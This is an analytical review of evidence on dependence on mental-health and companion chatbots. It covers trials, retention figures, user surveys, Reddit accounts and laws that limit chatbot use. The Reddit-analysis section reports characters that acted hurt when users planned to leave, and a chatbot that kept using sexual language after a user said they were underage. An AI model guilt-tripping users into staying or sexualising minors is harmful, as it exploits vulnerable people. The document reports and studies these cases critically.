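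After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about body image and weight had fallen by 19% among users at risk of eating disorders. These figures include any recovery that would have happened anyway, like that of the megastudy's trout group. However, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list in depression, anxiety and disordered eating, so natural recovery can't explain the whole improvement. Some of the rest may come from attention and hope, which a waiting list doesn't provide.

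People used Therabot for an average of six hours over eight weeks, or about six and a half minutes a day. That is close to the daily average of the open-ended group in the OpenAI–MIT trial. They rated their therapeutic alliance (trust and collaboration) with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist. Many started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

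Dartmouth's account includes no measure of emotional dependence. Patients can trust a therapist and still be content when treatment ends, so a high alliance score doesn't show that people needed Therabot. The account also gives only total hours of use. A separate figure for the second month would show how much people wanted to talk once nothing was prompting them.

Ash, a commercial chatbot from Slingshot AI, encourages users to return. After each conversation, it gives them a summary, suggestions and personalised openings for the next one. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 305 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash between May and September 2025. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations over ten weeks, but the study had no comparison group.

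Ash's users averaged nine hours with it, with a standard deviation of 11.5 hours, so some people must have used it far more. These heavy users matter most for studying dependence. After six weeks, users rated their bond with Ash at 4.09 on a five-point scale, and at follow-up many reported that Ash came to mind when they were distressed. They may have remembered a useful technique or longed to talk to Ash, and only the longing would suggest dependence.

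Therabot and Ash keep to mental health, but neither has a set conversation length or a course to complete. Their results therefore provide evidence about chatbot treatment but very little about bounded design.

### How many people keep using an app

The best-known retention figures are now old. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) used phone data from August 2017 to July 2018 to examine 93 popular Android apps, 59 of which had retention data. In the median app, of the people who installed and opened it, 69.4% opened it again the next day, 3.9% on day 15, and 3.3% on day 30. The 93 apps included Woebot and another chatbot, Wysa, whose usage did not stand out from the rest.

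The 30-day figure includes only people who open the app on day 30 itself, so someone who uses it every Sunday has a one-in-seven chance of being counted. Looser definitions of use give much higher figures. Baumel and colleagues cite a study of PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress, in which 41.6% of users were still active a month after installation and 19.4% after six months. Completing a course is a stricter measure, and fewer than 1% of users of MoodGym, an open-access website for depression, finished all its modules.

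Recent figures also depend heavily on what researchers count. *A one-stop shop* describes an app for adults with ADHD that people downloaded over 18,000 times between November 2022 and October 2023. About 12,000 people used it, and 6,400 came back. *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*, published in 2026, followed 655 users of the Medito app, most of whom intended to meditate for ten minutes a day. Half of the 655 spent about 16 minutes or less on it in the first month, or about one or two sessions.

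| App | Period | What researchers counted | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 59 mental health apps | 2017–18 | Opened the app on day 30 | 3.3% |
| Adult ADHD app | 2022–23 | Came back after first use | About 53% |
| Ash | 2025 | Held any session in weeks 7 to 10 | 43% |
| Medito | Published 2026 | Still engaged on day 30 | 16% |

The table can't show that Ash holds people's interest better than Medito. Ash users counted as active if they had just one conversation in four weeks. Hull and colleagues also included only people who had completed at least one follow-up assessment, which excluded anyone who tried Ash once and left. Medito's users stayed longer than those in Baumel and colleagues' sample, but people who join a study and state their intentions are probably more motivated than the average person browsing an app store.

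*Examining a brief web and longitudinal app-based intervention [Wysa]* uses another definition of retention, in a much larger dataset of 69,055 people in Singapore who used Wysa during the COVID-19 pandemic. It measures retention up to the last day on which someone started a conversation or exercise, and ignores visits in which they only opened the app. That seems a better definition for studying chatbots, but it makes the results hard to compare with older ones. Trials are also inconsistent in what they report. The Mental Elf describes a review of 117 trials, of which only two reported how many people started, how much they used the programme and how many completed it.

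### What payment and reminders do

According to *We Have Spent Time, Money, and Effort*, self-help programmes for mental health retain 40% to 100% of their users in studies but 3% to 4% in ordinary use.

The most extreme example is *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a four-week field study that gave 60 adults one of two generative chatbots for managing stress. Both chatbots remembered earlier conversations, and one also used data from a ring that tracked sleep, heart rate and activity. Participants completed an average of 12.9 of the 13 sessions, which were scheduled every other day. They received €60 for finishing. They also got an email about each session and another at 11 p.m. if they hadn't completed it, and the researchers rescheduled any session they missed.

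People kept attending even though many complained in the final questionnaire that the suggestions were generic or repetitive (63.0% of the group with the ring and 57.1% of the group without it). Near-perfect attendance therefore doesn't show that people enjoyed the chatbot, much less that they needed it. Stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 on a 40-point scale with the ring and from 22.4 to 21.6 without it, but the groups were not randomized and the difference in their rates of change was not significant. The researchers did not follow participants after the study, so it is unknown whether anyone would have attended a fourteenth session without pay.

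Even a fixed schedule may be too demanding if people are not paid to finish. In *Effects of a Chatbot-Based Intervention on Stress and Health-Related Parameters*, Schillings, Meißner and colleagues (2024) offered 59 stressed people two sessions a day for three weeks with a rule-based chatbot called ELME. Participants could win a gift card or, if they were students, earn course credits. They completed 58% of the modules. Of the 23 who skipped some, 19 said they had no time. ELME improved mindfulness but did not reduce stress.

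Reminders appear to help. In Hong Kong, people who received a daily email completed 7.86 of the ten topics on average, compared with 5.11 among people who didn't. A coding error prevented Tong and colleagues from assigning reminders at random as planned. They instead sent none to the first batch of participants and reminded everyone in the second, so the batches may have differed in other ways. HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 79 randomised trials in which reminders and human support increased engagement, while gamification did not improve retention.

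Human support may matter most after the first few weeks. *Engagement, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of the Self-Care and Coach-Supported Versions* reports a 90-day pilot trial of the Vira app with 55 people. Retention fell for three weeks in both groups, then levelled off among people with a human coach and kept falling among those without one. The trial was too small to establish much, and the total number of active days did not differ significantly between the groups.

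### Whether more use brings more benefit

If treatment works like a medicine, people who use more of it should improve more. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025), in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, reviewed 28 studies of apps for depression and anxiety. Pooling 13 of them gave a correlation of 0.16 between use and improvement. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common:

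0.16² ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

How much people used an app therefore explains very little of the difference in how much they improved. When Linardon and colleagues assumed a correlation of zero for seven studies that reported non-significant results without giving figures, the estimate fell to 0.11. Only about one in five of the individual associations tested was significant.

Even this small correlation may not mean that use caused the improvement. Linardon and colleagues point out that people may use an app more because it is helping them. The results from Ash fit that explanation. Among people who were already improving, those who used Ash for more days and minutes tended to have larger falls in depression, but nearly half of the sample did not respond to the treatment.

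Dropout makes it even harder to tell how app use relates to benefit. *Operationalizing Engagement With an Interpretation Bias Smartphone App Intervention* cites a review of more than 100,000 health app users, who stayed for an average of 5.5 days. The paper lists several possible reasons for leaving, including that users got what they needed or that the app lost its novelty.

| What happened to the users | First app | Second app |
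|---|---|---|
| Learned the exercise, felt better and left | 600 | 60 |
| Found it useless and left | 200 | 740 |
| Were too busy and left | 160 | 160 |
| Opened the app on day 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 30-day retention | 4% | 4% |

Both apps have the same retention, but the first has helped ten times as many of the people who left. Those who stay with the first app may be the ones the exercise hasn't helped yet, so heavier users would appear to improve less. People stay with the second app mainly because it happens to suit them, so its heavier users would appear to improve more. An analyst who had only the usage records and this correlation between use and benefit might well recommend the worse app.

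Measuring only people who return doesn't show why the others left. *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* reports significant improvements in anxiety, depression and wellbeing, but only 787 of the app's 3,237 users came back to complete another assessment. The other 2,450 may have recovered, got worse or forgotten about the app. A short survey of people who leave would help, and Tong and colleagues regret not including one. Linardon and colleagues call for trials that randomly assign people to different amounts of use. Such trials could also test bounded design if they measured dependence.

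### What low use can show about dependence

Low retention does limit how many people can be dependent on a particular app through regular use:

dependent share of all users = share still using the app × dependent share of those people

If 4% of an app's users open it daily after a month, at most 4% can have a dependence that involves daily use, and the real figure could be far lower. Suppose two apps each start with 1,000 users and have 40 daily users after a month. If two of the 40 would be distressed to lose the first app, and 30 of the 40 would be distressed to lose the second, the dependent shares are 0.2% and 3%, even though retention is the same. For an app with a million users, 3% would be 30,000 people. The 4% limit also applies to only one app, since people who leave may switch to another.

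Bounded design can hardly explain these low figures, since people abandon apps of all kinds and almost everyone leaves before reaching a planned ending. Baumel and colleagues note that meditation apps often suit repeated use over long periods, yet the median one kept only 4.7% of its users to day 30. Breathing apps had 0.0%, perhaps because people no longer need an app once they know how to breathe slowly. That would be an example of effective engagement, meaning enough use to get the intended result. Two apps built around peer support did best, at 8.9%, which suggests that people may return more readily for company than for exercises.

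A planned ending mainly affects the few people still using the chatbot, who are also the most likely to miss it. To learn how they cope, researchers need to question them after access ends. The Hong Kong trial comes close to doing this. Before the course, after ten days and at the final survey, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to use an online wellbeing programme in the coming week. The chatbot group's average rose from 3.49 to 4.00 during the course, then fell to 3.32. The course doesn't seem to have lastingly increased their interest in using such programmes.

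That is mildly reassuring about a short, scripted course, but the question was about intentions, not distress, and more than a quarter of the chatbot group did not answer the final survey. Tong and colleagues do not report how many people returned to Boon during the free week, although their system recorded use. That number would be a simple measure of how much people wanted to continue when they no longer had to.

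### Whether the safety is worth having

Critics can reasonably object that when few people finish a treatment, it is safer only because it is less useful. Someone who deletes an app on the second day won't become dependent on it, but the app probably won't have treated their depression either. *We Have Spent Time, Money, and Effort* warns that poor retention may make self-help programmes less effective and damage the reputation of later ones. If a course lowered depression scores by four points among the 4% who finished it and did nothing for anyone else, the average benefit would be 0.16 points per person who started.

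The bond that raises concerns about dependence may also be part of the treatment. Hull and colleagues found that people who reported a stronger alliance with Ash after two weeks improved more by week six. The alliance score explained about 9% of the variation in depression, which is more than the amount of use explains in Linardon and colleagues' meta-analysis. A designer who removed all warmth to prevent attachment might lose some of that benefit. But people who already felt better after two weeks may have rated Ash more highly for that reason, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

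This objection is stronger against courses that people abandon because they are tedious than against courses they leave because they have learned what they came for, and retention figures don't distinguish the two. Programs can also keep people in treatment without making the chatbot more lovable. For example, a coach who checks in every week gives people a reason to continue and can notice if they are getting worse. Coaches cost money, though, which is one reason companies turned to chatbots.

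A bounded chatbot's survival may have little to do with its popularity or retention. Woebot Health closed its app, Woebot, on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing authorisation. The company also wanted to use language models, but the agency had not decided how to regulate them in treatment. The closure isn't evidence that people had no use for a scripted chatbot, and it took Woebot away from everyone who still relied on it. Interviews with those users could show whether they grieved for Woebot as Soulmate's users grieved for their companions, or simply found another way to practise the exercises.

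## Surveys, chat logs and users' own accounts

Most of the trials lasted weeks, and their participants typically talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day. People who spend hours a day with a companion character, or who have had one for years, appear mainly in observational studies. In these studies, researchers record how people already use the products they choose, without random assignment.

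### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. Half of the original group had already used the platform for more than a year. The researchers measured how far chatting had become part of daily life (interaction intensity), whether people used the characters as companions, and how much they disclosed about themselves. They also measured well-being, including life satisfaction, mood and loneliness. The second survey added a question about time spent with people in person.

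Users' habits tended to persist from one survey to the next. Someone whose interaction intensity was one standard deviation above average at the start tended to be 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later, after adjustment for the other measures. Intense early use also predicted more companionship and disclosure later, but early disclosure predicted neither later intensity nor later companionship. This is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot strengthens the bond, though two surveys a year apart could easily miss a cycle that runs over days.

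People who were still heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the size of this path for interaction intensity:

effect through human contact = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being through reduced human contact, which is a tiny difference. A further −0.06 remained after Zhang and colleagues accounted for human contact, so contact explains less than a third of the association between chatbot use and lower well-being. These figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reduced contact mainly explains the association. The −0.06 was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't make it zero.

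The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about human contact only in the second survey. As with heavy use in the OpenAI–MIT trial, an outside event such as a close friend moving away could explain the lower human contact, the lower well-being and the extra chatbot use. Even if chatbot use replaces time with people, a time cap would help in this way only if users spent the hours they gained with others.

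The study also lost 62.9% of its participants. Most had stopped using Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Those who did not return tended to be heavier users and to have higher well-being. If many contented heavy users are missing, the study could make heavy use look worse for people than it is. Zhang and colleagues applied a correction based on each person's estimated chance of returning, but it can't account for reasons that the first survey didn't ask about, such as becoming too depressed to answer surveys or getting married and losing interest.

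Of the 439 who returned, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using the chatbots within a year without a planned ending. More intense users were less likely to have stopped, but people who had come mainly for companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else.

### How much chatbot use is emotional

Companies can observe far more people than any survey can reach. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which also covers the 981-person trial, describes an automated search of millions of ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as signs that a user was lonely or becoming dependent. Most conversations contained none. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that emotional conversations are uncommon overall but concentrated among a small number of users.

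Later company figures are also low. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, from September 2025, classed 1.9% of messages as concerning relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that share would be about 1.2 million people. These figures are more than a year old, and the models and their users have changed since.

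Surveys give much higher numbers than company figures. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent US surveys in which 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among teenagers, 12% used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Both sources can be right, because surveys count people while companies mostly count messages or conversations. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 50 recipes and once for advice about her mother counts in a survey as having sought emotional advice, even though nearly all her messages are about food.

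The same small share of emotional messages can occur with very different levels of dependence. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each, and 2% of all messages are emotional. Everyone might send two emotional messages, or 20 people might send only emotional messages while everyone else sends none. The need for a safeguard would be much greater in the second case. Company reports would be more useful if they showed how emotional use was distributed among users and how it changed for the same people over time.

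Conversation logs can't show how someone feels when the app is closed. Automated classifiers label only the text, and a message about grief may come from a person who is coping well. Each company also has data only on its own product and chooses its own definition of emotional use, so the companies' percentages are not directly comparable.

### Frequent visits and long sessions

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they were dependent on AI chatbots. The researchers compared their habits with those of the other 216.

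| Habit | Correlation with feeling dependent | Median answer, dependent group | Median answer, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they used chatbots | 0.53 | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| How their use had changed | 0.35 | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| Time since first use | 0.21 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent group |
| Length of a session | 0.17 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent group |

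Only frequency and growth in use differed significantly between the groups. Milton and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if it survived a correction for dozens of comparisons and exceeded 0.7 standard deviations. The difference in session length did not meet both criteria, but session length still had a correlation of 0.17 with feeling dependent, which in a sample this size is compatible with true values from about 0.05 to 0.28. The equivalent range for frequency is about 0.44 to 0.61. Frequency is clearly the better sign that someone feels dependent, though session length may be a weak one.

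Most participants also seem to have had fairly short sessions, since the median answer in both groups was the second point on a seven-point scale. If few of them talked for hours at a time, the survey can't show whether very long conversations are harmful.

The result is still a problem for limits based on session length, including state laws that require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours. A student who opens ChatGPT 20 times a day for three minutes each time uses it for only an hour in total, so she would trigger neither that warning nor a 15-minute cap on each session. Someone who spends one Sunday writing a story with a character might pass three hours, then not return for a month. To affect the student's use, a designer would have to limit the number of visits, require a wait between them, or respond when her use rises sharply.

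The correlation between frequent use and feeling dependent doesn't show that limiting visits would reduce dependence. People may use a chatbot often because they feel dependent on it, or call themselves dependent because they notice how often they use it. When participants explained why they felt dependent, many began by saying that they used chatbots frequently or constantly, so some of the correlation may reflect what people think "dependent" means. Milton and colleagues say their findings don't justify immediate policy changes. They also relied on participants' memories of their use, and people may remember how many times a day they open an app more or less accurately than how long they stay.

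The participants who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales. Their median response was the lowest possible for both "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" and a statement about being unable to bear losing access. They also tended to disagree that they relied too much on chatbots or felt uneasy without them. They did tend to agree with a statement about becoming fully absorbed.

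Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss something and that researchers should build new ones from users' experiences. The scales may instead be accurate, and there may have been little emotional dependence to measure. Only five of the 74 said they used chatbots for companionship-related reasons. Others described getting through a maths class with AI, asking it where to eat, or losing coding skills because they now mainly reviewed AI-written code. Most of these accounts describe overreliance on answers rather than emotional dependence.

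That explanation doesn't cover everyone. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious, and another had come to consult it more than people they knew. Scale items about "unbearable emptiness" may be too extreme to pick up this kind of reliance. Researchers would learn more by asking separately about reliance for decisions, schoolwork and comfort, then testing which is linked to frequent visits. Until they do, the finding about frequency applies mainly to young adults who use assistants for practical tasks, and may not hold for people attached to a companion character.

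Participants rated 15 design features, and only validation of their thoughts and feelings distinguished the two groups by the researchers' standard. The dependent group said validation somewhat increased their use. This fits what Shi and colleagues found about validation in the OpenAI–MIT trial and is open to the same doubt about cause and effect.

### From a task to a confidant

Interviews provide some evidence for Shi and colleagues' theory that emotional support often begins in the middle of a task. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 ChatGPT users and 15 Replika users who had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. Thirteen of the ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a tool or assistant, but about a third of the 15 had also found emotional support in it.

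A 37-year-old father started asking ChatGPT general medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later began to confide in it about how he was coping. A 23-year-old man who felt isolated after moving to a new city came to use it like a counsellor. These shifts did not require any change in the product. The father was already talking to ChatGPT about the subject that worried him.

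A strict topic limit might have kept the father's questions medical, but it would also have denied him comfort at a bad time. Such a limit is hard to apply, because asking whether a treatment hurts can be a request for information, an expression of fear, or both. Both men said a difficult event came before their emotional use of ChatGPT, so illness or loneliness may have contributed as much to their growing reliance as repeated exposure to the chatbot did.

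People also move in the other direction. About half of the Replika users had added practical tasks, such as writing or language practice, to a relationship that began as companionship. Many ChatGPT users resisted emotional conversations, some because they feared losing control and becoming dependent, so drift is possible but not inevitable. Manoli and colleagues deliberately recruited heavy users and asked them to recall how their habits had developed. Even if the sample had been random, five people out of 15 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about one in eight to three in five.

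Zhang and colleagues asked people in the larger Character.AI panel to describe their relationship with the characters in a few keywords, and used a language model to sort the answers. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, the number whose descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). Leaving out everyone who had quit probably makes the shift look larger than it was among all users. Character.AI also invites people to talk to characters, so the figures can't show how often someone who opens an assistant to fix a spreadsheet ends up confiding in it. Measuring that would require logs that follow the same people from their first practical request.

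### How reliance grows

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, examined 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before the company restricted minors' chats. The researchers found them by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", which favored posts about trouble. The proportions below therefore don't measure how common trouble is among teenagers who use the app.

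The teenagers who explained why they had started mentioned difficult feelings more often than fun. In 39 posts they described the app as a way of coping, and in 24 they mentioned loneliness or isolation. Ten posts mentioned creative uses and eight mentioned boredom. Some teenagers started casually and then used the app more. One used it only occasionally until depression set in, then it became a daily habit. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day.

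Fifteen posts described quitting and then returning. Some teenagers deleted the app when they felt clear-headed and reinstalled it when they felt low. Some had tried quitting repeatedly, which makes it less likely that time away is enough to teach people to cope alone. But teenagers who quit on their first attempt had less reason to ask a forum for help, so the posts probably overrepresent failure. A planned break might also work better if it came with another way to cope with feeling low.

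Transcripts should be able to show the same process as it happens, without relying on memory. But even in the conversations where Nguyen and colleagues found possible signs of overreliance, such as asking the chatbot for comfort or letting it judge one's feelings, the typical number of flagged messages was only four. Any dependence may therefore be scattered among ordinary remarks, and a safeguard that checks one message at a time could easily miss it.

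The 12 conversations with observable harm show how ordinary support can come to feel irreplaceable. One user said it was sad to be venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to turn to. Another repeatedly asked a chatbot how to interpret a girl's behaviour, then whether he should keep contacting her. A third talked to a character about her family problems and felt relieved afterwards. The character encouraged her to see a therapist, but she couldn't afford one. She would have faced the same obstacle if the character had ended the conversation by referring her to human help.

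These examples can't establish that the chatbot caused the harm. Nguyen and colleagues drew the transcripts from a survey of 303 Character.AI and Replika users, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats. People with the most embarrassing or distressing conversations may have refused. Most of the transcripts are also too short to show dependence developing. Only 63 people supplied files with usable dates, and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours.

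Some safeguards could use software to detect overreliance and then introduce a limit. Nguyen and colleagues tested three openly available language models and found that at least one setup could identify 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. All of them missed compulsive return and statements that the user no longer needed to talk to other people, which are among the behaviours most relevant to dependence. The test included only six examples of these two behaviours combined. The researchers also made flagged messages far more common in the test than in real conversations, where a larger share of the software's alerts would probably be false.

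### What makes leaving hard

Some users feel that leaving a chatbot is like mistreating someone. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. One user described a character that acted upset when told the user would be away for a while. Another knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it. Removing the character's displays of hurt addresses the problem more directly than reminding these users that they are talking to software, which they already know.

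Users also grow attached to particular characters. One user considered a companion dead after a model update changed its personality. Others noticed the loss of familiar wording and emojis. One person could have recreated a character on another service but thought it wouldn't feel like the same companion. In the smaller Character.AI study, only six posts described trying similar sites, and one teenager who had tried them still missed the original character. These accounts fit the prediction that the most attached users will find it hardest to switch apps when one imposes a limit.

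Some people nevertheless went to great lengths to keep a companion. They copied old conversations into new accounts or kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. One used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for the platform rather than wait for access to return. Another woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. An unexpected outage is harsher than a limit announced in advance, but it shows what a sudden cut-off could do to a heavily dependent user.

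For the larger collection, Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to infer from the text whether each user was likely to be a teenager, and no one verified the users' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have labelled that way. Reddit users who write about their chatbots are also unlikely to be typical of teenagers, and an account of distress can't show how many others were little affected by the same outage.

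In the smaller study, the most common step towards leaving was users realising what they had lost by using the app, which 40 posts described. Thirty-six posts asked for advice on quitting. Seventeen said that stricter content filters had made Character.AI too dull or frustrating to keep using, while 22 expressed distress or anger about changes to the platform. Making a chatbot less absorbing can evidently drive some people away without a time limit, but they may still have the loneliness that led them to use it.

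Eighteen posts described using the app less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busy with other things. Several of these teenagers had not set out to quit. Namvarpour and colleagues describe the urge fading once the teenagers had company offline, which suggests that limits may work better for people who have such company. Cutting back in this way may be much more common than 18 posts suggest, because someone who has lost interest in a chatbot has little reason to post about it on its forum.

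## Reminders, time caps and bans already in force

Companies and governments have begun to limit chatbot use without waiting for trials of such limits. Their measures range from a pop-up that anyone can dismiss to a ban on open-ended chat for users under 18.

### What each measure requires

ChatGPT has the mildest limit. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI introduced "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks". Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* describes OpenAI's sample pop-up, which suggests a break and lets users dismiss it by selecting "Keep chatting". OpenAI did not announce how long a session must last to trigger the reminder. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), the company measures success by return visits, not session length. Someone who takes the break and comes back an hour later still counts as a success.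 The reminder may therefore do little about frequent visits, which are a better sign of feeling dependent than long sessions.

Character.AI went much further with minors. On 29 October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that they could chat for up to two hours a day until then, and that the company planned to lower this limit in stages. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also gives 25 November as the date open-ended chat ended for minors.

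New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Companies must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), doesn't limit these notices to users of a particular age or require them to suggest a break. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

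California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must show a notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, except customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

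A stricter Californian law will soon replace those rules for minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. From 1 July 2027, companies that admit under-18s must by default limit them to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. They must also switch off push notifications and memory of past conversations, with some exceptions to the memory rule for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.

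Under the full text of Adam's Law (CalMatters, 2026), companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, simulating romantic interest or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. The law limits several of the settings that matter for a bond, including warmth, memory and how conversations close, while the older law mainly adds a notice. The trials of memory give little reason to expect much from the limits on memory, but the trials of warmth give some support to the rules on romance and affection.

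Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals the older provisions for minors, but most of its own duties don't start until 1 July. California therefore appears to have no break reminder requirement for the first half of 2027.

China's rules on humanlike AI apply to adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published them on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they came into force on 15 July. They cover services that offer the public sustained, humanlike emotional interaction. According to Just Security's summary, companies must remind any user to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and may not cater to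 users so excessively that it induces dependence. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and companies must provide a minor mode with time limits and alerts to guardians.

| Measure | Start date | Users covered | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reminder | 4 August 2025 | ChatGPT users | A "long session" of unpublished length | A pop-up suggests a break |
| New York law | 5 November 2025 | Users of AI companions | The day's first chat, then every three hours | A notice that the chatbot is not human |
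| Character.AI ban | 25 November 2025 | Under-18s | Age | No open-ended chat |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Known minors | Every three hours | A reminder about breaks and AI |
| China's rules | 15 July 2026 | Users of humanlike AI services | Two continuous hours | A break reminder |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | One hour per session or two hours a day | Chat stops unless a parent has changed the setting |

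Under all of these measures, adults only receive messages. The stricter measures apply only to minors, so they depend on knowing who is a minor. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, users could easily sign up with a false age, and anecdotally minors still gained access. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user whose chatbot continued using sexual language after the user told it, during role-play, that they were underage. Adam's Law tries to address this by requiring companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong expect regulations to set the standard for web users, and the proposed version does not accept a user's own statement of age.

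### What a three-hour trigger misses

For a trigger based on session length, a short calculation gives the number of reminders:

reminders in a session = session length ÷ trigger length, rounded down

A person who has twelve ten-minute chats a day spends 730 hours a year with the chatbot but never sees a break reminder under SB 243's rule, because no single chat reaches three hours. She would see New York's notice at the start of each day, 365 times a year, but it is only a disclosure that the chatbot isn't human.

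The heaviest user in the OpenAI–MIT trial averaged 27.65 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the 28 days. To trigger a three-hour reminder even once, that person would have had to fit six and a half days of average use into one sitting. The trial's association between heavier use and dependence therefore comes almost entirely from people such a reminder would never affect.

People spend longer on companion apps, but not usually in one stretch. A typical Character.AI session lasts 18 minutes, a tenth of the three-hour trigger, according to figures from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb cited by Sherwood News. The Decoder reports that Character.AI's chief executive puts the average user's time at 80 minutes a day, which would be between four and five sessions of that length. The two figures may not describe the same people, since Similarweb's data cover visits to the website.

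The table applies each limit separately to four patterns of use.

| Pattern of use | Three-hour trigger | Two-hour trigger | One-hour session cap | Two-hour daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve 10-minute chats a day | Never | Never | Never | Reached as the last chat ends |
| One 80-minute chat a day | Never | Never | After 60 minutes | Never |
| Fourteen 30-minute chats a day | Never | Never | Never | After the fourth chat |
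| One chat of three and a half hours a month | Once | Once | After 60 minutes | After two hours |

The person in the third row talks to a chatbot for seven hours a day, as some teenagers reportedly do on Character.AI, without reaching any of the session limits. The person in the last row reaches every limit despite using the chatbot far less than anyone else. A daily total at least identifies the seven-hour user. It would also work better than a very short session limit, which would interrupt her 12 times a day and probably teach her to dismiss the message without reading it.

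How these rules apply depends on what counts as one session. SB 243 does not define when an interaction stops "continuing", and Adam's Law does not define how long a break must be to end a session. If a company treats any return within an hour as the same interaction, twelve ten-minute chats with 40-minute gaps between them become a single interaction of 560 minutes, which would trigger three reminders. The user would get none if the company counted each chat separately.

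The two-hour daily cap in Adam's Law covers only chatbots under one company's control, so a teenager who uses two companies' products can get four hours a day. The cap would also affect only people who use a chatbot at least 1.5 times as much as Character.AI's average user. They may be the right group, but no trial has shown that harm begins at two hours a day, or that three hours in one sitting is worse than two.

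### What happened after the limits began

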